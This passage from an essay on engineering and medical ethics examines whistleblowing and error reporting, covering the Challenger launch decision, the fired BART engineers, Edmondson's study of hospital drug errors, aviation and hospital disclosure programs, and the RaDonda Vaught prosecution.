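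Mason and three vice presidents, including Lund, then made the decision themselves. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and Mason remembered this as an unemotional discussion of a judgment call. Neither they nor Boisjoly claimed that the engineers had any part in the final decision.

Lund told the Commission that he changed his mind because the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its rockets were ready to fly, he said, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his people could not do it. He said he had not noticed the reversal until several days later. McDonald and Boisjoly also said that the burden of proof had switched sides.

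The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have met that demand. Five of *Challenger*'s joints held, so no engineer could have proved that all of them would fail in the cold.

Hardy testified that the call was much like other discussions of flight readiness and that everybody had been free to speak. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to his thinking. The Commission instead found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "at the urging of Marshall", against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

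At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a case for launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anybody disagreed. According to Mulloy and Hardy, nobody did. Boisjoly, who was listening in Utah, later told the Commission that he would never take away managers' right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice, and that he had done all he could.

Boisjoly's silence on the open line is the hardest part of his conduct to judge. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. One sentence from Boisjoly might have revealed that. But he would have had to contradict four of his own executives in front of their customer, minutes after they had stopped listening to him. NASA's managers had also heard him argue for most of the evening and could have asked whether he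 had changed his mind.

### What McDonald would not sign

Hardy wanted the new recommendation in writing and signed. McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, expected that he would have to provide it, but he told Mulloy that he wouldn't and that it would have to come from the plant. Kilminster signed a one-page statement and faxed it at 11:45 p.m.

McDonald testified that he chose not to sign the launch authorization because he thought the decision belonged to the engineers who had all the data. He said the press was wrong to report that his supervisor had overruled him. The usual account goes further and says he refused to authorize the launch. The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* says he forced Kilminster to sign instead. Mulloy said he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster normally signed such papers anyway.

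Both may have been telling the truth, since McDonald may have expected a request that nobody made. His refusal was still resistance, because he was the company's representative at the site and signing the new recommendation would have been easy. But it could not stop the launch, because another manager could sign in his place and did.

McDonald then personally argued for delay. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that if anything went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the person explaining it to a board of inquiry. He gave three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, the ice he expected on the launch pad, and the weather at sea, where the booster recovery ships were fighting 30-foot waves. The two men told him that these weren't really his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on.

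When McDonald came back from collecting the fax, they were on the phone with Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle program, and he heard them discuss the ships and the ice. He assumed they had discussed the O-rings while he was out of the room. A member of the Commission asked whether he had considered going to the top officials himself. McDonald said he had been "absolutely positive" that the concerns had reached them, because that was how the system worked.

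Reinartz had decided earlier that evening not to take Thiokol's objections to Aldrich, although Aldrich could have been reached by phone from the building McDonald was in. Aldrich testified that he had known nothing of the objections, as did the head of shuttle flights at headquarters, the director of the Kennedy center and the launch director. The launch director said that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had been told.

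Boisjoly told Thompson the next morning that he hoped the launch was safe. He also hoped the crews would find the seals burned almost all the way through, so that somebody with authority would stop the flights until Thiokol fixed the joints. He watched the liftoff from the floor, leaning against Ebeling's legs. Thiokol's experts had expected a leak to blow up the boosters at ignition, so when the shuttle cleared the tower, Ebeling whispered that they had just dodged a bullet.

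### Punished for testifying

At a closed session of the Commission that February, McDonald heard testimony that he called "about as deceiving as anything I ever heard" in an interview broadcast by GPB. He raised his hand and said that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Rogers asked him to come down to the floor and repeat it.

In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly describes what happened to the two of them afterwards. Company lawyers told the witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing. He, McDonald and Thompson ignored this advice, and Boisjoly gave a commissioner a packet of his memos. From mid-March he was nominally coordinating the redesign of the seals, but others presented his work to NASA, sometimes after changing it without telling him. He learned later that Edward Garrison, the president of Thiokol's aerospace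 operations, had ordered the staff to keep him away from NASA. On 1 May Garrison scolded him for exposing the company's internal problems.

The next day Rogers asked both men about their current jobs. McDonald said he had not been demoted, but "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. Rogers called the suggestion of retaliation "shocking" and said the two should be promoted. Garrison replied that the company had changed many people's duties but hadn't demoted anyone. The company later told Congress that it had not meant to punish either man and should have been more sensitive to how its actions looked.

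Congress had more leverage than the Commission. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts, according to McDonald's obituary (KPBS, 2021). The company relented, promoted McDonald to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. The Standard-Examiner's *Allan McDonald, Thiokol engineer who refused to sign off on Challenger launch* says that Congress passed the resolution, but the threat seems to have been enough. The new joints worked when the shuttle flew again in 1988, and McDonald stayed at Thiokol until 2001.

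Boisjoly thought this rescue was mostly for show. In his account, McDonald got his old job back without a promotion, the people who had approved the bad joint directed the redesign, and some who had kept quiet were promoted. Boisjoly left the company in July 1986 and wrote his account within a few years, while the obituary covers McDonald's whole career, so the two may differ partly because they cover different periods. Boisjoly was also describing an employer that had treated him badly.

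By July, Boisjoly could no longer bear to work there. He went on sick leave, then on long-term disability pay at 60% of his salary for two years. In 1988, the year before the payments were due to end, he received the Award for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility.

Neither man seems to have suffered for what he said the night before the launch. Their troubles began after they testified, and Boisjoly says the company punished them "in varying degrees for our testimony". Thiokol also demoted some of the managers who had approved the launch, Marshall moved Mulloy and Reinartz to other posts, and Hardy retired early.

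### Did anyone break the rules?

NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. In that interpretation, managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell their superiors or act in time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged this in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published for the tenth anniversary of the disaster. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to protect the schedule, but she concluded that they had largely followed them. She blamed what she called the normalization of deviance. In her account, nobody knowingly decided to gamble with the crew's lives at any step. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided there was still a margin of safety, and accepted it, which set a precedent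 for the next case.

Much of the Commission's own evidence fits this. In July 1985, after an O-ring failed in another joint of the booster, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich found that the booster project did not class burned O-rings as an anomaly, so his office received no anomaly reports about them. Mulloy insisted under oath that the Challenger launch had broken no rule, because the official launch criteria set no minimum temperature for the joints.

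Thiokol's engineers had taken part in this too. The August 1985 presentation included reasons to keep flying. That December, according to the Los Angeles Times, McDonald wrote to suggest taking several items off the list of open problems, including the O-ring in the joint nearest the nozzle. He told the Commission that he had only wanted to reduce paperwork, because a full-time task force was already working on the seals.

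Boisjoly's difficulty on the conference call is easier to understand in light of earlier flight decisions. For several years, everyone involved had cited measurements and margins to justify flying with damaged O-rings. He was now asking them to stop based on photographs and his own judgment, and NASA asked him for numbers, as it usually did.

Vaughan's account fits other facts less well. McDonald had sat through many flight reviews and had always had to show that his hardware was ready, down to very minor defects, so reversing the burden of proof was not routine. Whether the managers followed the reporting rules is also disputed. Mulloy thought the O-rings were a matter for his own level of the organization, but Aldrich said the program required managers to bring critical problems to him. Since 1982, NASA had classed the rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

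Vaughan explains well why Mulloy and Reinartz saw no need to call Aldrich about the O-rings, but not calling him was still a bad decision. Her account matters for using Boisjoly as an exemplar because it suggests that the night before the launch was very late to resist. The better time was 1985, when he and McDonald were still helping to explain why the shuttle could fly.

### The engineers who went over their managers' heads

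Boisjoly and McDonald kept to their chain of command until the Commission called them, but three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) bypassed theirs. While the rail system was being built around San Francisco, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder came to doubt the automatic system that would control its trains. They had no authority to delay the opening, and when they failed to get their managers' attention, they approached Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board.

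According to Friedlander's *Case Three Engineers vs BART*, Hjortsvang explained that the approach to Helix was a last-ditch attempt to make management notice a threat to the whole project, and he felt that the worst thing Helix could do was go public. But the dispute came before a public board meeting in late February 1972, where Edward Burfine, a consulting engineer, presented the criticisms. Westinghouse, which was supplying the control system, and BART's engineering consultants defended the system, and the board sided with management ten votes to two.

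The Online Ethics Center notes that it is unclear whether Helix or the three engineers hired Burfine, and that one source gives the vote as eight to two.

Management then worked out who had gone to Helix. On 2 or 3 March, depending on the source, it told the three to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART fired them without giving written reasons. Hjortsvang says the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

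The trains started running on 11 September, after two postponements. According to BART's own history, meeting even that date took a maximum effort from its engineers and staff. On 2 October, a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont station and into the lot beyond, though nobody died. Accounts usually attribute the accident to a faulty electronic part that gave the train the wrong speed. There is no sign that the three engineers had predicted this fault, but the accident does support their broader complaint that the control system was not ready.

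The accident did not get them their jobs back. They sued BART's management for $885,000, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional society in their field, filed a court brief supporting them. It argued that an engineer's duty to protect the public is an implied part of the employment contract, so an employer may not fire someone for honoring it. In *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, Unger refers readers to his book *Controlling Technology* for the full text and warns that *Divided Loyalties*, a 1980 book about the affair, mainly presents management's point of view.

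If the court had accepted the argument, the public safety clause in engineering codes would have given engineers some legal protection as well as a duty. But the three settled before trial, reportedly for $75,000 before lawyers' fees, less than a tenth of what they had asked for, and no judge ruled on the argument.

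## When do people report their own mistakes?

Boisjoly, McDonald and the BART engineers objected to other people's decisions. Someone who finds his own mistake can more easily stay silent. We can't tell from LeMessurier's case how many people do, because nobody writes about an error that stays hidden. Better evidence comes from hospitals and aviation, where errors are common enough to count and where regulators and managers have tried to get people to admit them.

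### Why the better units had more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organizations learn, joined a team of Harvard researchers measuring drug errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, she tested this on eight randomly selected units from two urban teaching hospitals.

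For six months, trained investigators looked in each unit for drug errors that had harmed a patient or could have. They read the charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Edmondson also sent a questionnaire about leadership and working relationships to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, observed and interviewed people in each unit and ranked the eight units by how openly they discussed mistakes.

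Contrary to what Edmondson expected, the investigators recorded more errors in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Errors correlated about as strongly with the quality of relationships in the unit and with how well staff thought it performed. Differences in how ill patients were did not explain the pattern, which got slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for them.

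She thought it more likely that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The best evidence is in a note to the paper, where she separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only from volunteered reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also appeared in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance. If the better-led units had been more careless, their charts should also have shown more errors.

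The second researcher's ranking also closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. The manager of the unit he ranked as most open thought it essential not to punish people for their errors. At the other extreme, a nurse whose mistake had injured a patient said she felt "on trial" in front of her boss. Another nurse, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, told the researchers she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

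A low error count can therefore mean that people are not reporting their mistakes. Suppose one unit makes ten errors a month and reports eight, while another makes twenty and reports two. Judged by its reports, the second unit looks four times as safe, though it makes twice as many mistakes. A hospital that rewards low counts would reward the second unit and give the first a reason to report less.

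Edmondson studied only eight units, and one of her more direct measures gave a weaker result. The staff's own score for willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. She also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they reported, so her data don't show that open units are safer. They suggest that the teams that most need to learn from their errors may be the least likely to reveal them.

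Edmondson's later work made this idea famous as psychological safety, a group's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without suffering for it. The 1996 paper does not use the term. She told Harvard Magazine that psychological safety belongs to small work groups, typically of four to twenty people, and depends heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. Two wards in the same hospital can therefore differ a great deal, even under the same official policy on errors.

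### Reports that the regulator never sees

Aviation relies less on good managers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the US, can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so pilots who break a rule have a reason not to tell the agency. The FAA set up a reporting program after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that parts of the aviation system had not been sharing what they knew, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the private pilots' association AOPA.

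The FAA's reporting program began in April 1975. By August the FAA had arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it thought people would say more if their regulator could not find out who they were. The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else. NASA runs it well because it has no power to punish any of them. NASA managers pressed Thiokol to support launching Challenger in 1986, but in that case NASA was the customer and had a schedule to keep.

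The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the program protects people who file reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the date on the strip, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved before it analyzes the report and publishes its findings. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, and says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidence.

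The FAA may still learn of the violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude. In that case it can formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
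- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

Only the pilot has the returned strip, which proves that he filed a report. AOPA says pilots often file to get this protection. That seems fine, since NASA learns just as much from a pilot who files to protect himself. But because filing is voluntary, the reports can't show how often errors happen. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports go beyond the first reading and enter the system's database.

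The program doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards any report of one, with the name still on it, to the FAA and either the accident investigators or the Department of Justice. A pilot who descends too low and misses a hill by fifty feet can claim the protection, but one who makes the same mistake and hits the hill can't, though the difference may only be luck. There are good reasons for this limit, since the public would hardly accept immunity for a fatal crash and accident investigators need names, but it leaves people without protection when they have the most to fear.

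### Admitting fault and paying for it

Hospitals have long feared that telling a patient about an error will provoke a lawsuit. Until 2001, the University of Michigan Health System generally gave each claim for compensation to a defense lawyer. In July 2001 it began investigating claims itself. When it found that its staff had made an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. Otherwise, it explained its conclusion and fought the claim if necessary. By February 2003 it had tied the policy to its work on patient safety, and its risk managers were also investigating injuries that employees or families reported.

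*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September 2007. Several people who ran or worked with the program helped evaluate it.

| Monthly average | Before July 2001 | After February 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
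| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Claims without a lawsuit, per 100,000 | 4.90 | 3.77 | −23% (could be chance) |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |

The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000, and the median time to settle a claim from 1.36 years to 0.95.

This before-and-after study had no comparison hospital that kept the old policy, so it can't separate the policy's effect from everything else that changed in the same years. In 1994 Michigan had capped some kinds of malpractice damages and required patients to give six months' notice before suing. Insurers across the state reported fewer claims from 2000 to 2007, so claims against Michigan's hospitals might have fallen anyway. Kachalia and colleagues point out that the health system's own actuaries had predicted a steady rate of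 claims, and that the actual rate was more than 25% lower. That is some evidence that the policy reduced claims, though much weaker than a comparison group would have provided.

They claim only that the hospital admitted its errors without raising its costs, and the data support that. The hospital had feared a sharp rise in claims, which would probably have been visible despite the falling trend.

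It is less clear whether staff told every injured patient the truth. The hospital paid about 53 claims a year before the program and 32 afterwards. Kachalia and colleagues suggest several innocent reasons for the drop, such as fewer injuries or patients who wanted only an apology, but acknowledge that it may raise doubts about whether staff disclosed every error. They could not check, because the hospital did not record which claims had begun with its own disclosure.

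The number of incidents staff reported to the hospital's risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. As in Edmondson's units, this is probably because staff reported a larger share of incidents, not because the hospital became six times as dangerous. The program doesn't explain the whole increase, because reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000. The figures also don't show how many people reported their own mistakes, because an "incident" could be any concern about anybody.

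Michigan's doctors also had less to lose than most. The health system employed nearly all of them and owned the company that insured them. It usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national databank that records malpractice payments. A surgeon with her own insurer and a reputation to protect might have been less cooperative.

### A nurse on trial

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville responded very differently to an error by RaDonda Vaught, who worked there. In December 2017 she went to fetch Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was recovering from a brain injury and needed a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet, but it listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When nothing came up, she used an override that unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium,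 which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

The Vanderbilt Hustler (2022), the university's student newspaper, reports that she ignored or overrode five warnings at the cabinet. She then missed other signs that she had the wrong drug. Versed is a liquid, while vecuronium is a powder, and the cap on the vecuronium bottle reads "Warning: Paralyzing Agent." She injected the drug and left Murphey to be scanned. By the time the staff discovered the error, Murphey was brain-dead.

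Vaught reported her mistake immediately, as many accounts say, but only after a colleague had found it. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a second nurse showed her the bag, asked if this was what she had given the patient, and told her it was vecuronium. Interview notes from a federal inspection, reproduced on the medical website ZDoggMD, say that Vaught then told the physician and the nurse practitioner. She was honest at once instead of blaming somebody else or saying she couldn't remember. But she could not have kept the mistake secret, as LeMessurier thought he could, because another nurse already knew.

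The hospital was much less honest. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that the hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators, though the law required it to, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death in public. Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip.

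Federal inspectors visited in the autumn of 2018 and concluded in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) that the hospital's failures had put all its patients in immediate danger. The hospital's policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but gave no instructions for monitoring patients who received it. State health officials also thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but did not discipline it. They had first closed Vaught's case without action, then reversed that decision, and she lost her license in 2021.

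On 25 March 2022 a jury found her guilty of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. In May the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. If she completed it, the conviction would be removed from her record.

Prosecutors did not accept that this was an honest mistake. Chad Jackson, an assistant district attorney, said Vaught had "multiple chances" to pay attention, according to Advisory Board (2022). KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* reports that he compared her to a drunk driver who kills a bystander, and said she was worse because it was as if she had driven with her eyes closed. Prosecutors also treated the override as reckless. Their office said the case was about one careless nurse, not her profession, and did not ask for prison.

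Vaught's lawyer answered that she could not have recklessly ignored warnings if she believed she had the right drug. Vaught had told the nursing board that the cabinets were causing delays and that nurses used overrides every day, even for a bag of fluids. A hospital pharmacy official testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before, but a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution said all the nurses were having delays in late 2017.

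The prosecutors had a reasonable point that missing so many warnings is different from a slip of the hand. An exemption for honest mistakes need not cover every mistake that someone admits afterwards. Aviation's rules would not have protected Vaught either, since the FAA's waiver doesn't cover accidents and a death counts as one. But her candor gave the prosecution evidence. The jury heard a recording in which she told investigators she had "probably just killed a patient".

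### Did the verdict silence other nurses?

Professional bodies were sure that the conviction of nurse RaDonda Vaught would discourage people from reporting their mistakes. The American Nurses Association's *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, issued jointly with its Tennessee counterpart, condemned "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes." The phrase is slightly misleading, because the state prosecuted her for the error, not for the report. Begley (2022), chief nursing officer of the American Hospital Association, wrote in a statement of the same title that the verdict would have "a chilling effect on the culture of safety." The critical-care nurses' association, AACN (2022), warned that punishment "drives problems into the shadows."

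Many nurses already feared the consequences of making mistakes before the verdict. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) cites a federal database of surveys from 2021 that covered 191,977 staff in 320 American hospitals. More than 45% felt that their mistakes counted against them, and more than 59% worried that the hospital kept mistakes in their personnel files. The answers had improved slightly over the previous decade. Because all of these surveys preceded the verdict, they provide a baseline for measuring its effect but can't show whether it had one.

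Fear of blame also exists outside the US. According to *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, 61% of nurses surveyed in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, thought they could lose their registration or job for reporting a medication error.

For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital about the case between May and July 2022, in the weeks after Vaught was sentenced. All eight thought the publicity might make nurses slower to report errors. Some were also troubled that Vaught's hospital had not supported her, and one said it had been able to "sit back and watch her burn".

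Some also said they had become warier of overrides, and some would no longer act on a doctor's spoken order, even if waiting for a written one delayed the patient's care. This is plausible, and a travel nurse in KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* said much the same about overrides. But eight volunteers' predictions of what nurses will do are weak evidence of what nurses did. Dekeseredy and colleagues describe their study as one of few to "quantify" the professional bodies' concerns, but interviews with eight people can't do that.

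In March 2024, without waiting for better data, Kentucky's legislature gave health workers immunity from criminal charges for unintentional harm, with exceptions for willful or malicious acts.

### If nobody else knows

In July 1978, LeMessurier believed he could keep the flaw in his Citicorp Center design secret. Most protections for people who report errors do less than they seem to for someone who believes the error can stay hidden.

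The FAA's waiver of penalties gives a pilot good reason to report an error that a controller may have seen on radar. A pilot who is certain that nobody noticed gains nothing from the waiver, but the promise of anonymity means he risks little by reporting, and the form needs no postage. That may be enough for a decent person to file.

Anonymity would not have helped LeMessurier much. A pilot's error is usually over by the time he reports it, so NASA can remove his name and the flight and still pass on the lesson. LeMessurier's tower in New York was still in danger. Nobody could have welded plates over its joints without knowing which building it was, and naming the building would have identified its designer. An anonymous report would have been useful only to other engineers, who might have checked their own bolts.

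The ten-day limit would also have been awkward for LeMessurier. It can start when people become aware of a mistake, which helps those who find an old one, but it can also start when they should have become aware. In his case, that was arguably years earlier.

Michigan's approach fits LeMessurier's case better. The hospital told a particular patient about a particular error and paid for it, much as his insurers paid most of what Citicorp recovered. But a hospital can't admit an error that its staff have kept from it. A staff member has to report the error first, and the policy can only make reporting less frightening.

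Edmondson's data on hospital units come closest to a test of this. The number of errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports rose most clearly with the quality of the nurse manager. Other people may have known about some of these errors, and the sample was tiny, but the result suggests that a manager's attitude matters most when staff could have kept a mistake hidden. Several of the nurses who spoke to Dekeseredy had come to expect punishment. They described being disciplined, or threatened with discipline, for minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had not reported themselves.

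## What did the successful cases have that the others lacked?

Edmondson's study of hospital units suggests that people's surroundings affect whether they admit a mistake. Surroundings may also affect whether speaking up does any good. LeMessurier got his tower repaired and Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, while Boisjoly, McDonald and the three BART engineers did not succeed. Those who succeeded were in very different positions from those who didn't, and may not have been braver or wiser.

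The table compares the cases on seven conditions, three of which need defining. Power to stop is formal authority to prevent a launch, approval or use, not just to advise against it. The default rule is what happens if nobody acts. The burden of proof means who must prove their case, those who say something is safe or those who say it is dangerous.

| Condition | LeMessurier | Kelsey | Boisjoly | McDonald | BART engineers |
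|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | None over the tower | Yes, while her superiors kept her on the case | None | Could refuse to sign, but another manager could sign instead | None |
| Default rule | Tower stays in use, unrepaired | Drug goes on sale after 60 days | Launch | Launch | Trains start running |
| Burden of proof | On him, to show danger | On Merrell, to show safety | On the engineers that night, to show danger | On the engineers that night, to show danger | In practice on them, to show the system was not ready |
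| Clarity of the evidence | One chance in sixteen a year | Obvious gaps in the application, but no sign of birth defects | Photographs and mixed test results, no number | The same, plus ice and rough seas | Doubts about an unfinished system |
| Someone willing to listen | The insurers' expert, the architect, the bank, the city | Her supervisor and fellow reviewers | Other engineers, but not the executives who decided | Two NASA managers, who did not tell their superiors about the O-rings | One board member |
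| Protection from ruin | His own firm and $2 million of insurance | A government post and superiors who did not give in | None | None until Congress stepped in | None |
| Remedy at hand | Steel plates welded over the joints | Keep waiting, since other sleeping pills were on sale | Wait for warmer weather | Wait for warmer weather | Delay the opening, with no quick repair |

### Why Kelsey could wait and Thiokol's engineers could not

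If nobody had acted, the tower would have stayed in use with weak joints, the drug would have gone on sale, the shuttle would have launched, and the trains would have run. Only Kelsey could postpone the outcome herself. She could do it by sending a letter listing what was missing from the drug application, and could do it again when the next sixty days were nearly up.

Thiokol's engineers also had a remedy. They wanted NASA to wait for a warmer morning, which might have come two days later. Waiting would have been much simpler than welding plates over two hundred joints in an occupied skyscraper.

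The burden of proof made a much bigger difference. If Kelsey had needed to prove thalidomide dangerous when she wrote her first letter in November 1960, she would have had no evidence. The *British Medical Journal* published the Scottish doctor's letter about nerve damage seven weeks later, and the news about birth defects came a year later. Merrell could have started selling the drug almost at once.

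If the engineers had needed to show only that nobody had demonstrated the boosters were safe at 29°F, they could have made their case with a single chart on the night before the *Challenger* launch. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F. Boisjoly and McDonald lost the argument even though they knew far more about their hazard than Kelsey knew about hers.

Kelsey's power to block thalidomide was also less secure than it looks. McDonald wouldn't sign the new recommendation, but the launch went ahead because Kilminster could sign it. Kelsey would have been in the same position if her supervisor had given the thalidomide file to a reviewer Merrell preferred, as Murray had suggested. Refusing to approve something stops it only if nobody else can approve it. The law put the burden of proof on the company, but it did not guarantee that Kelsey would judge whether Merrell had met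 it.

### A sharp number and a known repair

LeMessurier does not fit this pattern, because he had none of these formal advantages. He could not close the tower or order the repair, so nothing would change unless he convinced other people that a new and admired building might fall down. Yet the bank had tentatively approved his plan by 3 August, six days after he drove to Maine to work through the figures.

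One reason LeMessurier succeeded is that he could quantify the risk. When the insurers' lawyers asked how big a storm it would take to bring the building down, he could answer that such a storm came about once in sixteen years. Boisjoly had told NASA that he couldn't quantify his concern. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials later said they had not accepted the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together."

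LeMessurier's precise figure helped him persuade people, though it may have been badly off, since corner winds now seem to have been less dangerous than he thought. Boisjoly's worry was vague but correct. The engineers at Thiokol should not have needed a precise figure, because even a small and poorly known chance of failure is a good reason to wait when a delay lasts a few days and a failure kills seven people.

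LeMessurier also brought a repair and a rough estimate of its cost. He explained both, along with the defect, to John Reed in a meeting that lasted half an hour, according to Morgenstern. The Thiokol engineers proposed a minimum launch temperature. This was just as practical and would have caused little disruption that week, but Mulloy heard it as a new rule that might ground the shuttle until April.

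People may also have believed LeMessurier more readily because he was accusing himself. An engineer who says his own building could collapse has nothing obvious to gain by exaggerating. Nusbaum, the construction manager, summed up LeMessurier's approach as "I got a problem, I made the problem, let's fix the problem." Boisjoly was asking a customer to accept a delay, and the BART engineers were criticizing a system that other people had designed and were defending. Citicorp, by contrast, had a strong interest in finding out whether its building was safe.

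### Listeners without authority

The engineers who lost found people who took them seriously, but none of those people could act in time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that the officials who decided to launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. So officials at the top of NASA may well have been willing to listen, but the engineers' concerns could reach them only through Mulloy and Reinartz, who did not pass them on.

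The three BART engineers had support from their profession. Roy Anderson, who according to Friedlander held several offices in the California Society of Professional Engineers, was among the engineers who reviewed the dispute and corroborated the essentials of their account. Unger reports that BART's management refused to discuss the firings, citing pending or possible legal action. The society then sent the state senate a report on poor engineering at BART. A staff study also found that the project was not going well, but it did not address what had happened to the three men.

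A listener with authority is the only condition that both successful cases clearly had and all the others lacked. It is also the least informative condition, because having someone with authority listen in time is almost the same as succeeding. It would help more to know why Kelsey's supervisor and Wriston listened and Mason did not. The number, the ready repair and the burden of proof explain part of that. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, some people have also argued that Thiokol's senior managers were worried about a bid for a new booster contract, though this is hard to establish.

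### Was LeMessurier really safe?

In hindsight, LeMessurier looks well protected. He had his own firm, so no employer could fire him, and he had liability insurance. The bank eventually settled for $2 million, the limit of his policy, according to Design Observer (2006).

But he did not know that in July 1978. He faced the prospect of long litigation, probable bankruptcy and professional disgrace. The policy covered less than half of even the lower estimate of the repair cost, and the bank could have sued for the rest. The insurance was enough only because Citicorp chose to accept it. An explanation of why he spoke should therefore be based on the risks he could foresee at the time.

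Boisjoly, McDonald and the BART engineers had even less protection and also spoke up, so lacking protection did not silence anyone in the table. It did affect what happened to them afterwards, and it may have silenced others whose names we don't know.

### How much was character?

The conditions in the table seem to explain success better than the decision to speak up, since people spoke up under both good and bad conditions. Character may explain some of what the conditions don't. Two groups of researchers have studied character by interviewing people whom others admire.

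The classic study is *Some Do Care* (1992) by the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon. They consulted philosophers, theologians, historians and other scholars to set criteria for a moral exemplar, then chose 23 Americans who met them. The book concentrates on five, including Suzie Valadez, who fed and clothed thousands of poor Mexicans, and Virginia Durr, a civil rights activist in the South. According to Spirituality & Practice, they shared qualities including singleness of purpose, and high standards for themselves combined with charity towards others.

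*What moral heroes are made of*, a newspaper column in the Observer-Reporter, draws on the book to argue that such people act without weighing costs and benefits or struggling with themselves. In *Embracing the complexity of moral action* (2016), Chuck Huff, a psychologist at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, and Almut Furchert likewise note a widely shared finding that exemplars often feel they "must" do the moral thing.

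LeMessurier only partly fits this pattern. He felt he had no choice, but only after considering silence and suicide, and because the odds were so bad and so clear. If he had calculated one chance in five hundred, he might have felt much freer. Someone with no inner struggle would have been more like Colby and Damon's exemplars, but perhaps a less useful model for students, since most engineers in his place could expect to struggle.

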